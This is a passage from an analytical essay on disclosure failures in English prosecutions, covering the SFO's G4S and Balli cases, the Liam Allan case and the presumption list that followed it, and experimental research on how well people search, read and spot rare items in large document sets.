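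The overwhelming majority of the staff the inspectors interviewed admitted that the SFO had an "optimism bias". They said that people who have worked on a case for years become too sure it will end well, and that some staff believed managers wanted to hear only good news and would regard dropping a charged case as a failure. HMCPSI thought this belief was exaggerated, because managers often agreed to stop cases. Even so, the belief could affect the reports in the same way whether or not it was true.

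Optimism cannot explain everything, since the team could not have reported the punctuation fault before it knew about it. The case drive is better evidence of optimism, because the team had known since early 2021 that the drive needed to be listed properly. A list of unfinished tasks would probably have been more useful to the managers than a forecast, because a task is either done or not, which leaves less room for optimism.

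HMCPSI said the case "did not fail due to a lack of hard work", or because it lacked resources in its later stages. Staff said that almost every request for help succeeded once the SFO had made the case a priority. Much of the apparent disagreement with Altman, who had called resources the fundamental problem in the Serco case, is about timing. Anexsys arrived 15 months after initial disclosure, and the SFO had taken staff off the case in the quiet months of 2021, when extra people could have listed the contents of the case drive. By late 2022 it could pay for more readers, but they could not tell the court why somebody had made a decision in 2021.

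### Balli from 2014 to 2022

The Balli companies fraudulently obtained bank loans, supposedly to buy steel and other commodities. They went into administration in 2013, owing their creditors about $600 million more than they could pay. The SFO accepted the case in May 2014, investigated in secret until it searched several addresses in September 2016, and charged five people in March 2020. One director pleaded guilty. At the trial in September 2022, the jury convicted two defendants and acquitted another. The SFO did not proceed against the fifth, who was in poor health.

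The file was at least as daunting as the one in G4S. It contained about 8.5 million documents, some in Farsi and eight other foreign languages. One person reading 60 documents an hour would need about 81 working years to finish. The companies' auditors had supplied about 2.5 million of the documents, and several parties claimed that some of these were legally privileged, meaning they contained confidential legal advice that prosecutors may not see.

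The team dealt with privilege first. In December 2016, more than three years before the charges, it sent the defendants the search terms it had used and those it proposed to use to pick out privileged documents, and asked for their comments. It also circulated a detailed plan. When it wanted to send the foreign-language documents to a translation service, it told the defence and set a deadline for objections. Independent barristers then decided which documents were privileged. The team sent out their decisions in batches, and anyone who disagreed could go to the High Court. Nobody made a significant challenge.

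This must have been slow and rather tedious, but it let the team deal with objections years before the trial. HMCPSI thought it was an important reason the case succeeded.

The same case controller stayed throughout. The SFO appointed a lead disclosure barrister 15 months after accepting the case. That barrister stayed for over seven years, designed the privilege plan and recommended block listing.

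Search terms had reduced the 8.5 million documents to a little over 140,000 that might be relevant. Reviewers looked at all of these, but wrote individual descriptions only for those that met the disclosure test and listed the rest in blocks. They also gave the defence whatever metadata existed for the documents in the blocks, such as a file's date or author. The disclosure management document explained the method to the court and the defence and included a guide to searching the metadata.

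Block listing is appealing because it removes most of the work of describing documents, though they must all still be read. Reading 140,000 documents at 60 an hour takes one person about 16 months. If describing a document takes five minutes, describing all of them would take nearly seven years more.

The risk of listing documents in blocks is that more depends on the reviewers' judgment. If a reviewer wrongly decides that a document does not help the defence, it goes into a block, and the metadata may be the only sign that it exists. Two of the three reviewers in the Serco case made this kind of mistake. However, the Serco minute did have its own entry on the schedule, but the description was useless, and the defence might have learned more from a file name and a date.

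One defence barrister in Balli complained that the team seemed to have given each device a single block description, and called this "clearly inadequate". Such descriptions resemble the two-line schedule in G4S. Balli differed because the team had searched the documents, reviewed the hits, and told everyone what it was doing, whereas the G4S team declared that a drive contained nothing disclosable, with no record of how it knew. The barrister did not press the complaint far, and HMCPSI judged the Balli team's method proportionate and lawful.

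### Testing the comparison

The table sets out the main facts about the two cases. They come from HMCPSI, except that the G4S charging date is the SFO's.

| | G4S | Balli |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Several million | About 8.5 million |
| Length of case | October 2013 to March 2023 | May 2014 to trial in September 2022 |
| Time from charge to trial | 28 months to the second trial date | 30 months |
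| Settlement with the company | Yes | No |
| Case controllers | Five | One |
| Disclosure officers | Ten appointments | Five people |
| Lead disclosure barrister | No consistent one | The same one for over seven years |
| Internal disclosure strategy | Not updated after 2019 | Never updated |
| Log of disclosure decisions | No entries for 2021 | Incomplete, but most decisions recorded somewhere |
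| Use of block listing | The SFO's whole case drive in one entry | Over 140,000 search hits, all reviewed |
| Defence search terms for disclosure | Many, in June 2021 | None |
| Result | Three acquittals without a trial | One guilty plea, two convictions, one acquittal, one defendant not tried |

The Balli prosecution was not especially well run. None of its five disclosure officers had enough experience to direct the work, and several suffered from stress. The last one, a lawyer with no background in criminal disclosure, joined about six months before the trial. A temporary officer brought in to fill a short gap stayed for more than nine months. Of seven disclosure barristers appointed in August 2020, three left very quickly and two were "not successful". The team dropped parts of its quality assurance as the trial approached, and served four schedules after the trial started. If the judge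 had been less patient or the defence more aggressive, the case might have failed, and inspectors might have blamed some of these problems.

Both prosecutions had inexperienced disclosure officers, a neglected strategy document and improvised staffing. These problems may all have made failure more likely, but they cannot explain why G4S collapsed and Balli did not.

HMCPSI put most weight on continuity and block listing, but two cases are weak evidence that either mattered. Even if continuity made no difference, one of the two cases would probably have had more of it, with an even chance that it was the successful one. The inspectors also knew how each case had ended before they reviewed it, and a decision such as keeping the initial searches narrow looks worse to someone who knows that the case ended badly.

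The events of the G4S prosecution are better evidence that continuity matters than the contrast with Balli, and they would be just as convincing without that comparison. The people who made the decisions about the settlement documents had left or were unavailable, and nobody had recorded their reasons, so the SFO could not explain the decisions to the court.

The Balli team also kept poor records, so newcomers could not quickly find out what it had decided. But they could ask the case controller or the lead barrister, who had been there throughout. A long case seems able to manage with patchy records if the same people stay, and perhaps with changing staff if the records are good. The G4S team had neither stable staff nor good records. The comparison cannot show whether good records alone would have been enough, because neither team kept them.

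The inspectors describe G4S as a ten-year case and Balli as a six-year one, but by their own dates G4S took about nine years and four months from acceptance to trial, and Balli took more than eight years. The time between charge and trial was almost the same. Extra time probably doesn't explain the Balli prosecution's success, although its team had used the years before the charges much better.

The settlement with G4S is a more serious complication. It created documents that the SFO had to consider disclosing to the defence, and the late disclosure of some of them helped to end the case. A more stable team might have handled these documents properly, but the Balli prosecution had no equivalent settlement to deal with.

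The defence's conduct is harder to judge. HMCPSI said the G4S defendants' late engagement contributed to the loss of the first trial date, and perhaps slightly to the loss of the second. Mondaq's *Punctuation issues leave question mark over historic SFO convictions* objects that this ignores how much more the prosecution knows about its own files.

The facts mostly favour the defence. The court had ordered the defendants to propose search terms by 20 April 2021, the day their defence statements were due, and the SFO appears to have agreed. The defendants were six weeks late, but the judge said he did not criticise them for waiting. One defendant had asked for his own work emails and diary, and the SFO gave the strange reply that it would not hand over so much material "regardless of whether the disclosure test is met". The defendants also had good reason to press hard. The Serco trial had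 collapsed over disclosure five weeks before they served their statements, and some SFO staff had originally investigated both companies. The SFO did turn out to have missed documents.

HMCPSI credited Balli's success partly to early engagement with the defence. That engagement did help with privilege, but when the Balli team asked the defendants for search terms to help find disclosable documents, none supplied any. The inspectors still valued the repeated invitations because they left the defence lawyers with no convincing way to attack the SFO's methods just before the trial. This was useful to the prosecutor, but the requests in G4S, though late and inconvenient, did more to help find documents.

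Balli's success shows that the disclosure process survived until the end of a trial, but not how many of the disclosable documents the team found. The inspectors do not report that anyone sampled the roughly eight million documents the search terms excluded. Autonomy was the SFO's main review system until 2018, so the Balli team probably used it for at least some of its early searches. The inspectors do not discuss whether those searches allowed for punctuation. The defendants' lawyers would have had little reason to ask, because they had not proposed any searches of their own.

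A fuller account of the G4S failure exists. In 2023 the SFO hired Herd Consulting to analyse the root causes of the collapse. When asked for a copy, the SFO (2024) confirmed that it held the information but refused to disclose it, arguing that releasing details of its investigation processes could compromise future cases.

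## The Allan case and the rule requiring officers to reveal more

Disclosure can also fail in a case small enough for one officer to handle. In December 2017 the prosecution of Liam Allan, a student accused of rape, collapsed because nobody on the prosecution side had properly read the messages on the complainant's phone. The government later made officers pass more material to prosecutors. Police say this rule has added a great deal of work for little benefit. They have some evidence of the extra work, but much less about how far the rule has helped.

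### The messages on the phone

In January 2016 a woman told the Metropolitan Police that Allan had raped and sexually assaulted her on several occasions. Allan said the relationship was consensual. *A joint review of the disclosure process* (2018), by the Metropolitan Police and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), later reconstructed the case. The investigating officer sent the woman's phone to a police laboratory to recover deleted messages, and the download contained more than 57,000 lines of message data. He searched it but did not record how, so the review could not establish whether he had used keywords, skimmed it or read only part of it. In February 2016 he noted in the police crime report that the download contained nothing relevant.

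The CPS received the crime report that September. The prosecutor who authorised the charges in February 2017 did not ask about the phone. The officer then produced a schedule of unused material that listed three items and left out the download. A second prosecutor, who had taken over by then, did not correct the omission.

In his defence statement in June, Allan asked for all the text messages between him and the woman, and for her social media messages about the relationship. The officer replied that there were a few Snapchat messages and that a wider check of social media was not "proportionate or necessary". In November the prosecution's barrister asked whether anyone had looked at the full download. The officer said there was nothing relevant on it, and the two agreed not to give it to the defence. Shortly before the trial, another barrister took over the prosecution because the first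 had become unavailable.

At the start of the trial, Allan's barrister asked for the download. The officer gave the new prosecution barrister the same assurance as before. The prosecution barrister planned to read the download overnight but could not, and handed a copy to the defence on 28 November, the day the woman gave evidence. The defence barrister asked for more time because there was so much material, went through it overnight and found messages that undermined the prosecution. The judge discharged the jury on 30 November, and the CPS dropped the case two weeks later. The joint review does not quote the messages, but Police Professional's *Disclosure failings see twice as many cases collapse* describes them as proving Allan's innocence.

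### How much of it was volume

In an email on 4 December, the officer wrote that because he dealt with so many phone downloads, he had "wrongly assured" himself that he had looked through all of this one. By his account, the number of phones was more of a problem than the size of any one of them, although this download alone would have taken about 48 hours to read at three seconds a line, which is more than a working week. His explanation is plausible, since someone who works through one download after another could easily misremember which ones he had finished. But he wrote it after the trial had collapsed, when he had an obvious reason to blame his workload, and the review gives no figures for that workload.

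Volume may explain why the officer did not read everything, but it does not explain his other mistakes. Adding the download to the schedule would have taken one line, and describing his search would have taken a few more. He did not need to read all 57,000 lines. By June 2017 the defence had said which messages it wanted, and he could have started with those. The review does not mention a second search of the download. The defence barrister found the important messages within two days of receiving the download. Knowing Allan's side of the story in detail helped the barrister, but the officer had known its outline since the police interview.

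Five other people relied on his search: the inspector who referred the case to the CPS, two prosecutors and two prosecution barristers. The review does not record any of them reading the download before the trial. In the Serco case, three reviewers had at least opened the crucial minute. Here there was only one search, and each later assurance repeated its result. Asking the officer how he had searched the phone might have exposed the mistake, but asking whether it contained anything relevant could not, because he apparently believed his own answer.

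The Metropolitan Police and CPS found no evidence that anyone had withheld the download deliberately. They blamed "error, lack of challenge, and lack of knowledge", and did not list the volume of material as a cause. Both organisations were judging their own conduct, though the findings reflect badly on both.

The same officer had investigated another man, Itiary, who spent four months in prison awaiting trial before the CPS dropped his case over phone messages that the police had held for some time. The law firm Saunders describes both cases in *The heavy cost of disclosure failures in criminal proceedings*. Either carelessness or overwork could explain two such failures by one officer, but the problem is unlikely to have been confined to him. After Allan's trial, the CPS reviewed all its live rape and serious sexual assault cases and dropped 47 of them over disclosure, according to Counsel's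 *The great disclosure debate*.

### The 2017 joint inspection

Inspectors had described much the same problems in July 2017, the month the officer refused the wider check. *Making it fair* (2017), a joint report by the prosecution and police inspectorates (HMCPSI and HMIC), examined 146 ordinary Crown Court cases. In most of them the investigating officer also handled disclosure. The force told Fisher's review that such officers are often less experienced, whereas fraud teams are more likely to have experienced disclosure officers (minutes published as *Metropolitan Police*, 2024).

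The finding that almost a quarter of the schedules were "wholly inadequate" needs a small correction. The inspectors chose 90 of the cases at random. Of those, 20 (22%) had wholly inadequate schedules and only 17 had schedules that complied fully. The inspectors picked the other 56 cases because the CPS's computer system had recorded them as disclosure failures. Including those raises the wholly inadequate figure to 27%, but 22% is a better guide to ordinary cases. With a sample of only 90, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 32%.

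Many of the bad schedules were short. In one attempted rape case, the police had made extensive forensic, CCTV and witness inquiries, but the schedule listed only the emergency call and the custody record. Another had ten entries with titles such as "crime report header" and no description of what the documents contained. Among the defective schedules from the random sample, the main fault was poor descriptions in two-thirds and missing items in about a fifth. Officers often did not understand why anyone needed a good description.

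Prosecutors should have sent these schedules back, but they usually worked with what they had, which the inspectors called a "culture of acceptance". Some marked items as not disclosable even though they could not have known from the descriptions what the items contained. One prosecutor called keeping a record of disclosure decisions "a luxury", and in almost half of the random sample the record was missing or wholly inadequate.

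Police and prosecutors blamed a lack of time and money. HMCPSI and HMIC blamed training and supervision, arguing that the problems were older than the recent budget cuts. This argument is not very convincing, because the oldest cases in the sample dated from 2013, and Police Professional puts the CPS's budget at least 30% below its 2010 level. The inspectors were probably right about training, because an officer who does not know what a description is for will write a bad one however much time he has. But they did not show that workload was unimportant.

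The inspectors found a complete failure to disclose material that would have helped the defence in only two of the 90 random cases. A bad schedule therefore did not usually lead to a known loss of evidence. However, the inspectors worked from case files, which probably would not have included a message that nobody had noticed on a phone.

### A list of material to reveal

The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, commissioned a wider review of disclosure in December 2017. The UK government attributes the review to the joint inspection, and Allan's case made headlines a few days after it was commissioned. The review reported in November 2018, as New Law Journal's *Proper disclosure requires payment* (2018) records, and recommended a "rebuttable presumption" that certain types of material meet the disclosure test, including crime reports, incident logs and earlier accounts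 by witnesses. The prosecution can still withhold such material, but has to justify doing so.

Fisher's Home Office review dates the list to guidelines issued in 2018, but it was only a recommendation then. In January 2020 it was still on hold until better tools were available for redacting (blacking out) personal information, according to CPS's *NDIP Progress Report January 2020* (2020), an update on the national disclosure improvement plan. The list took effect on 31 December 2020, three years after Allan's trial, according to the *Policing Productivity Review* (2023), an official study of how the police use their time.

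Under the new rule, officers asking the CPS for a charging decision must send it everything on the list, even items they think fail the disclosure test. This was a reasonable response to the inspection, because an officer can recognise a crime report without being able to judge whether it helps the defence.

The weakness of the rule is that it still depends on prosecutors reading what they receive and asking questions about it. In Allan's case, the CPS had the crime report, which mentioned the phone download, five months before it authorised the charges, but nobody followed this up. Prosecutors have since improved somewhat. During a later inspection, the share of cases in which they reviewed the defence statement and advised the police on it rose from 41% to 60%, according to the Criminal Bar Association's *CBA response to HMCPSI report on disclosure of unused material*. But when they found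 that the police had mishandled unused material before charge, they told the police in only 16% of cases, up from 6%. By July 2024 the CPS had a caseload of more than 72,000, and Fisher was not surprised that overstretched prosecutors sometimes failed to challenge officers.

A list can also discourage officers from thinking about anything that is not on it. The 2017 inspectors had already found that some police computer systems offered a drop-down menu of standard documents, and that officers often ticked those without considering what else they had. Police told Fisher that the new list had similarly turned disclosure into a tick-box exercise, which made it more likely that nobody would look critically at important material. The police had an interest in complaining, though, and Fisher cites no measurement of how often this happened. People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one may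 develop a similar habit of ticking boxes without thinking.

### The data from five forces

The main evidence about the list comes from an unpublished study by the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces of England and Wales. The council collected data from five forces in 2023, and Fisher reports three of the findings. The amount of material that officers passed to the CPS had risen by 167% on average since the list took effect. The list covered an average of 65% of unused material, and between 60% and 80% of the material it covered failed the disclosure test.

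The numbers behind these percentages are fairly small. The *Policing Productivity Review* cites police data showing that the average file sent to the CPS contained six unused items in 2020 and 16 in 2023. That is also a rise of 167%, so both figures probably come from the same exercise. If the list captured 65% of the 16 items, it captured about ten, of which two to four met the disclosure test. That is a precision of 20% to 40%, which is not obviously bad for a safeguard meant to be broad.

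The study did not measure how many disclosable items fell outside the list, and the reported figures do not show how many of the two to four disclosable items on it officers would have sent anyway. If the six items in the average 2020 file already included all of those two to four, the list has only created work, but if they included just one, it has at least doubled the disclosable material that prosecutors see.

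The list may not account for all of the increase. On the day it took effect, the police also had to start completing a 17-part form for almost every file and sending full schedules before charge. The amount of digital material was growing too. The police chiefs were also not neutral, since they told Fisher at a meeting recorded in *National Police Chiefs' Council Disclosure Portfolio* (2024) that the categories were too broad and that they would welcome a full review of them.

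Much of the extra work is redaction. The 16 items in an average file came to 129 pages and 49 minutes of recordings. The *Policing Productivity Review* allowed two minutes to redact each page and one and a half times the length of each recording, which gives 5.5 hours per file. But it also found, from samples in four forces, that building a simple file took 14 hours on average, with about 20% of that, or just under three hours, spent on redaction. Both figures are rough, but even the lower one is a lot of time for a simple case.

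Some of this redaction may be unnecessary even under the present rule. One review found that officers did not always use their discretion over what to send. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, responded that the list is too wide and impractical. The *Policing Productivity Review*, however, describes sending everything on the list as a requirement. If official reviewers disagree about whether officers have a choice, cautious officers will probably send everything, just as they avoid block listing.

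### The 532,000 hours

A larger estimate, often cited in arguments about disclosure, is that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 building files for cases in which the CPS decided to take no further action. Fisher equates this to 306 officers working on nothing else for a year, and the government repeated the figure when it announced its reforms in *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*.

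The *Policing Productivity Review* estimated these hours by multiplying about 38,000 files by the 14-hour average from its four forces, where individual files took between 4.8 and 23 hours. The total may be too low because the average leaves out complex cases, such as child abuse files, which Kent Police estimated take 112 hours each. But the Review's total covers work on the whole file, and the list is only part of that work.

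Some of this time was also well spent. The CPS needs a file before it can decide against a charge, and some of these cases presumably ended because the file contained something that helped the suspect. Allan's case should have ended that way. According to the Metropolitan Police and CPS, the inspector might not have referred it to the CPS if she had known about the messages. Even several days of an officer's time would have been worth spending to avoid the trial and Allan's nearly two years on bail.

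### The case for a wide net

Defence lawyers can argue that holding back an important document is a worse mistake than sending an unnecessary one, because it can put an innocent person in prison, while the other wastes some redaction and reading time. HMCPSI and HMIC describe a man accused of robbery who said from the start that his supposed victim was a violent drug dealer who had robbed him. Neither the police nor the CPS checked for intelligence supporting his story until a prosecution advocate reviewed the case just before the trial. The intelligence existed, and the prosecution dropped the case by offering no evidence. By then the man had been in custody for more than six months.

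Defence lawyers and rights groups made this kind of argument to Fisher about the wide definition of relevance, and it applies to the list as well. But some defence lawyers also complained that prosecutors disclosed too much in complex cases to "cover their backs", leaving the defence to sort through it. Legal aid lawyers are also less likely to have good search software. Investigators told Fisher that they had decided not to pursue some cases with merit because the redaction and scheduling would take too much work. A wide definition of relevance may therefore protect some defendants at the expense of victims whose cases never reach a prosecutor.

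There seems to be a strong argument for having some list, but a weaker one for keeping every category on the present list. Some categories probably produce disclosable items much more often than others, and dropping the least productive ones might save a lot of work at little risk. The averages Fisher reports do not show which categories these are.

### The decision of July 2026

In February 2026 Sir Brian Leveson, who had reviewed the criminal courts for the government, recommended abolishing the list, subject to the results of trials already under way. In July the Home Office accepted this only in part. It kept the list for now, saying that full removal "might be an over-correction" because officers could overlook disclosable material, which in the worst cases could lead to miscarriages of justice.

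Two pilots will inform what happens next. Police in the Southeast are testing a shorter list with tighter definitions and examining whether rape and other serious sexual offences need different treatment. The other pilot, in Merseyside and Cheshire, covers domestic abuse cases, and early signs suggest it saves the police and the CPS time and reduces redaction.

Keeping the list for now seems sensible, but the pilots will not show whether it should be shortened if they measure only time. Somebody also needs to find out how much disclosable material a shorter list would miss. This should be fairly easy, because officers have been sending prosecutors the material on the full list since the end of 2020. Forces could take a random sample of old files, apply the shorter list to them and count the disclosable items it would have left out. If the shorter list would have missed something in one file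 in every hundred, a sample of 300 files would have a 95% chance of including at least one such file.

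## Experiments on how well people review large volumes

Experimenters can estimate how often reviewers miss documents, because they either know the right answers beforehand or check afterwards for what people missed. Inquiries into failed prosecutions cannot provide such an estimate. The experiments below used American lawsuits, X-ray images, and sometimes letters on a screen. None tested English disclosure officers, so their percentages are at best a rough guide to how often those officers miss documents.

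### Searching: 20% instead of 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested how well lawyers could search the files of a real case. The lawyers were defending a company in a $237 million lawsuit over the building of San Francisco's BART railway. The files held about 40,000 documents, totalling 350,000 pages. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and asked the paralegals for further searches. Work on each request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

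On average, the searches found 20% of the relevant documents, with results ranging from 3% to 79%. Precision was 79%, so most of what the lawyers read was useful.

To calculate recall, the experimenters had to estimate how many relevant documents the lawyers had never seen. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be impractically large. The experimenters instead looked where the missing documents were most likely to be, using a method that Blair (1996) later described in *STAIRS Redux*. If a lawyer had accepted the results of a search that required four terms, they looked for documents containing some but not all of those terms, which form 14 groups according to the terms they contain. They drew random samples from the groups and sent them to the same lawyers, who did not know that these were not ordinary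 search results.

Suppose a search found 40 relevant documents and the samples implied that the near-miss groups contained another 160. Recall would then be 20%, or lower if other relevant documents contained none of the four terms, since those would not be in any of the groups. Sampling error aside, the published 20% is therefore a maximum.

Recall was low mainly because people used different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but the people involved had often called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting began with someone saying that they all knew why they were there. One technical device had at least five names across different documents. The experimenters spent more than 40 hours tracing those names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

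It is less clear why the two lawyers were so confident. Nearly everything they opened was useful, so they might have mistaken precision for recall. But Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, reports that they sometimes asked for more searching when precision was close to 100%, and sometimes declared themselves satisfied after it had dropped sharply. Blair later preferred an older explanation, that people find some relevant documents so easily in a large collection that they assume few remain hidden. Other people have been overconfident too. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, cite a 2009 experiment in which most people thought they had found between 51% and 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

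The famous 20% figure understates how well the lawyers found the documents that mattered most. Their recall for documents they had labelled "vital" was 48%, give or take 15 points, although they had said they needed all of them.

Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on search systems, objected that the searchers could have found more by using broader queries and accepting more irrelevant results. He was probably right that they could have done somewhat better, but they had no reason to try because they thought they had succeeded. The study also covers only one lawsuit and one search system from the 1980s, so its method is more widely useful than its percentage. The Balli team, for example, could have sampled near-misses in the same way.

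Blair and Maron also argued that recall falls as a collection grows. Some single words in their collection matched more than 10,000 documents, too many to read for one request. Searchers add terms to shorten the list, but each added term also removes some relevant documents. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of a particular term, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. A search requiring one such term would find 49% of the relevant documents on average, and a search requiring five would find less than 3%. These estimates are too low, because documents about the same subject share vocabulary and people run more than one search, but the argument helps explain why earlier tests, on collections of fewer than 760 documents, had given encouraging results. The average SFO case has 125 times as many documents as Blair and Maron's collection.

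### Reading: reviewers who disagree

Reviewers who read every document don't have to guess which words it contains, but they often disagree about whether it is relevant. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) compared three sets of judgments by professional assessors on 49 topics. A common measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both assessors marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. If one assessor picks four documents and another picks three, with two in common, the overlap is two out of five, or 40%. The overlap between Voorhees's assessors ranged from 42% to 49%. Grossman and Cormack say these figures are among the highest reported.

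Lawyers might do better, since a legal request is more precise than a general subject. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) studied documents that the US Justice Department demanded when the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI. In the original review, 225 attorneys went through 1.6 million items in about four months, at a cost of $13.6 million. They marked about a tenth as "responsive", meaning that they matched the department's request. Two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reread the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the attorneys' decisions.

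Team A agreed with the original review on 76% of the documents and Team B on 72%, but mostly on documents that plainly did not matter. Team A would still have agreed with the attorneys 71% of the time if it had assigned the same number of tags at random. Of the 488 documents that the attorneys had called responsive, Team A found 49% and Team B 54%. Overlap with the original review was only about 16% for each team.

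The disagreement makes it hard to say how accurate anybody was, because accuracy in reviewing legal documents is measured against another person's judgment. Roitblat and colleagues used the original review as one possible standard. They had also asked Oot himself, a senior Verizon litigator, to settle the 1,487 cases where the two teams disagreed, and Grossman and Cormack later used the settled answers as an alternative standard. Both calculations used the same tags from the two teams.

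| Standard of correctness | Team A recall | Team A precision | Team B recall | Team B precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attorneys | 49% | 20% | 54% | 18% |
| Teams' answers, with disputes settled by the litigator | 77% | 61% | 84% | 56% |

Neither standard is satisfactory. The original attorneys had worked under great pressure, and few of them knew much about the case. The settled answers inflate the teams' scores, because whenever the two teams agreed, the calculation counts both as correct. Team A's true recall might be near 49%, near 77% or somewhere else.

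Even a perfect reviewer would score badly against an imperfect standard. Suppose 50 documents in a collection really help the defence, and a senior lawyer finds 40 of them but wrongly marks 40 others. Measured against the lawyer's list of 80, a reviewer who marks exactly the right 50 has a recall of 50% and a precision of 80%. Voorhees similarly concluded from her data that the practical limit for any search system was about 65% recall with 65% precision, because people did not agree with one another more closely than that. Anyone who promises to find 95% of the disclosable documents therefore needs to say whose judgment decides which documents are disclosable.

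Disagreement among assessors does less damage to comparisons between methods. Voorhees found that search systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever assessor's judgments she used. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), which repeats several of the agreement studies on newer material, describes this stability as the reason researchers can reuse collections of judged documents. A prosecutor could therefore learn from an experiment that one way of reviewing documents works better than another, without learning how much either misses.

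Reviewers may disagree because the question is unclear, which clearer instructions might fix, or because some of them make mistakes, which better checking might fix. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, examined a sample of documents on which a senior lawyer had overruled the first reviewer in a 2009 research exercise. They thought more than 90% of these documents had a clear right answer, so either the first reviewer or the senior lawyer had made a mistake. To show that disagreement does not imply ambiguity, they also asked eleven lawyers, judges and academics which of 25 printed letter Ts were taller than they were wide. The eleven gave nine different sets of answers, although a ruler would have settled every case.

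The 90% is probably too high for disagreements in general. The senior lawyer considered only decisions that a competing team had appealed, and teams presumably appealed the ones they expected to win. Grossman and Cormack also made the final judgments themselves. But the exercise does show how easy it is to overlook errors of omission. The senior lawyer overturned only 2.6% of the decisions to reject a document, but these came to 1,100 documents, more than a fifth of all those finally counted as responsive.

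If many of the errors are careless, a second reader should help. At least one of Team A and Team B marked 72% of the documents that the original attorneys had called responsive, compared with about half for each team alone. Unrelated errors would have given 76%, so the teams' errors were mostly, though not entirely, independent. But the two teams together marked 2,067 documents, four times as many as the attorneys had. Full agreement also becomes rarer with more readers. Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at the software company Autonomy, compared seven teams that had reviewed the same 28,000 documents. All seven agreed on 43% of the documents, and all seven considered only 9% responsive.

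The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, by contrast, were almost perfectly consistent when they unknowingly judged the same documents twice. They were the principal lawyers in the case and were judging answers to their own questions. Perhaps much of the inconsistency elsewhere comes from dividing the work among people who understand the case less well, which any very large review has to do.

### Watching: tiredness and rarity

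Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied British radar operators, published the classic experiment on fading attention in 1948. People spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that, their performance hardly got worse.

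Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It may be a poor model of document review, because an email stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, whereas a double step is gone in a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about X-rays. Roitblat and colleagues thought fatigue had "almost certainly" affected the Verizon review, which ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, but they did not measure it.

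People can also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are fresh and have unlimited time. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other everyday objects in simulated X-rays of luggage. When the share of bags containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people who rarely find anything look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there.

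Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added known cancers to the ordinary workload of breast radiologists, who missed 30% of them. When half the images in a set showed cancer, they missed 12%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also cites a miss rate as high as 95% among airport screeners. That figure comes from tests in which undercover agents tried to get weapons through, so it is weak evidence about the effect of rarity.

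*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis of these experiments, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separates two possible causes of misses. People might become worse at telling a target from a harmless object, or they might demand more evidence before reporting a target. The average change in their ability to tell the two apart was small and could easily have been due to chance. Their threshold for reporting a target rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

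The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. The larger experiments in the synthesis found smaller shifts, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Early experiments with radiologists gave mixed results. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff found that people missed few rare targets if they could correct their last answer, and concluded that in many misses people had pressed "no" by mistake, out of habit. Later experiments, including some by Wolfe's group, found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

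The tendency to miss rare targets was considerably stronger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, because people then learned how rare the targets were. In experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, it appeared only with such feedback. Document reviewers seldom get feedback, so they may miss fewer rare items than the luggage experiments imply. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start counting borderline cases as members of the rare category. A disclosure officer who did that would waste time but would not hide anything from the defence. None of the experiments in the synthesis asked people to read documents, so it cannot show whether reviewers would miss rare documents or flag too many.

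Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Forcing people to wait before answering, splitting the image into two parts, and using eye trackers to show people which areas they had not looked at did not remove it. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but left the effect intact, and having two people search gave mixed results. Telling people to pick the object most like a target in every image did eliminate the effect, but it also meant raising an alarm over every bag, and the effect came back when the experimenters added a second step to dismiss the false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, though rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

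The most promising remedy is to plant extra targets. Wolfe's group found that a burst of images with frequent targets and feedback improved detection afterwards, but also raised the number of false alarms. Becker and colleagues scattered 50 planted targets through the task, and students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In one experiment the detection rate rose from 68% to 76%. But when students had to look for two kinds of target and the planted ones were all of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. Airports already project fake weapons into images of real luggage, mainly for training and monitoring. Disclosure teams could similarly add planted documents that help the defence to the files awaiting review. This might help reviewers notice emails like the planted ones without helping them notice an unfamiliar kind of board minute.

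### Trusting a tool that is usually right

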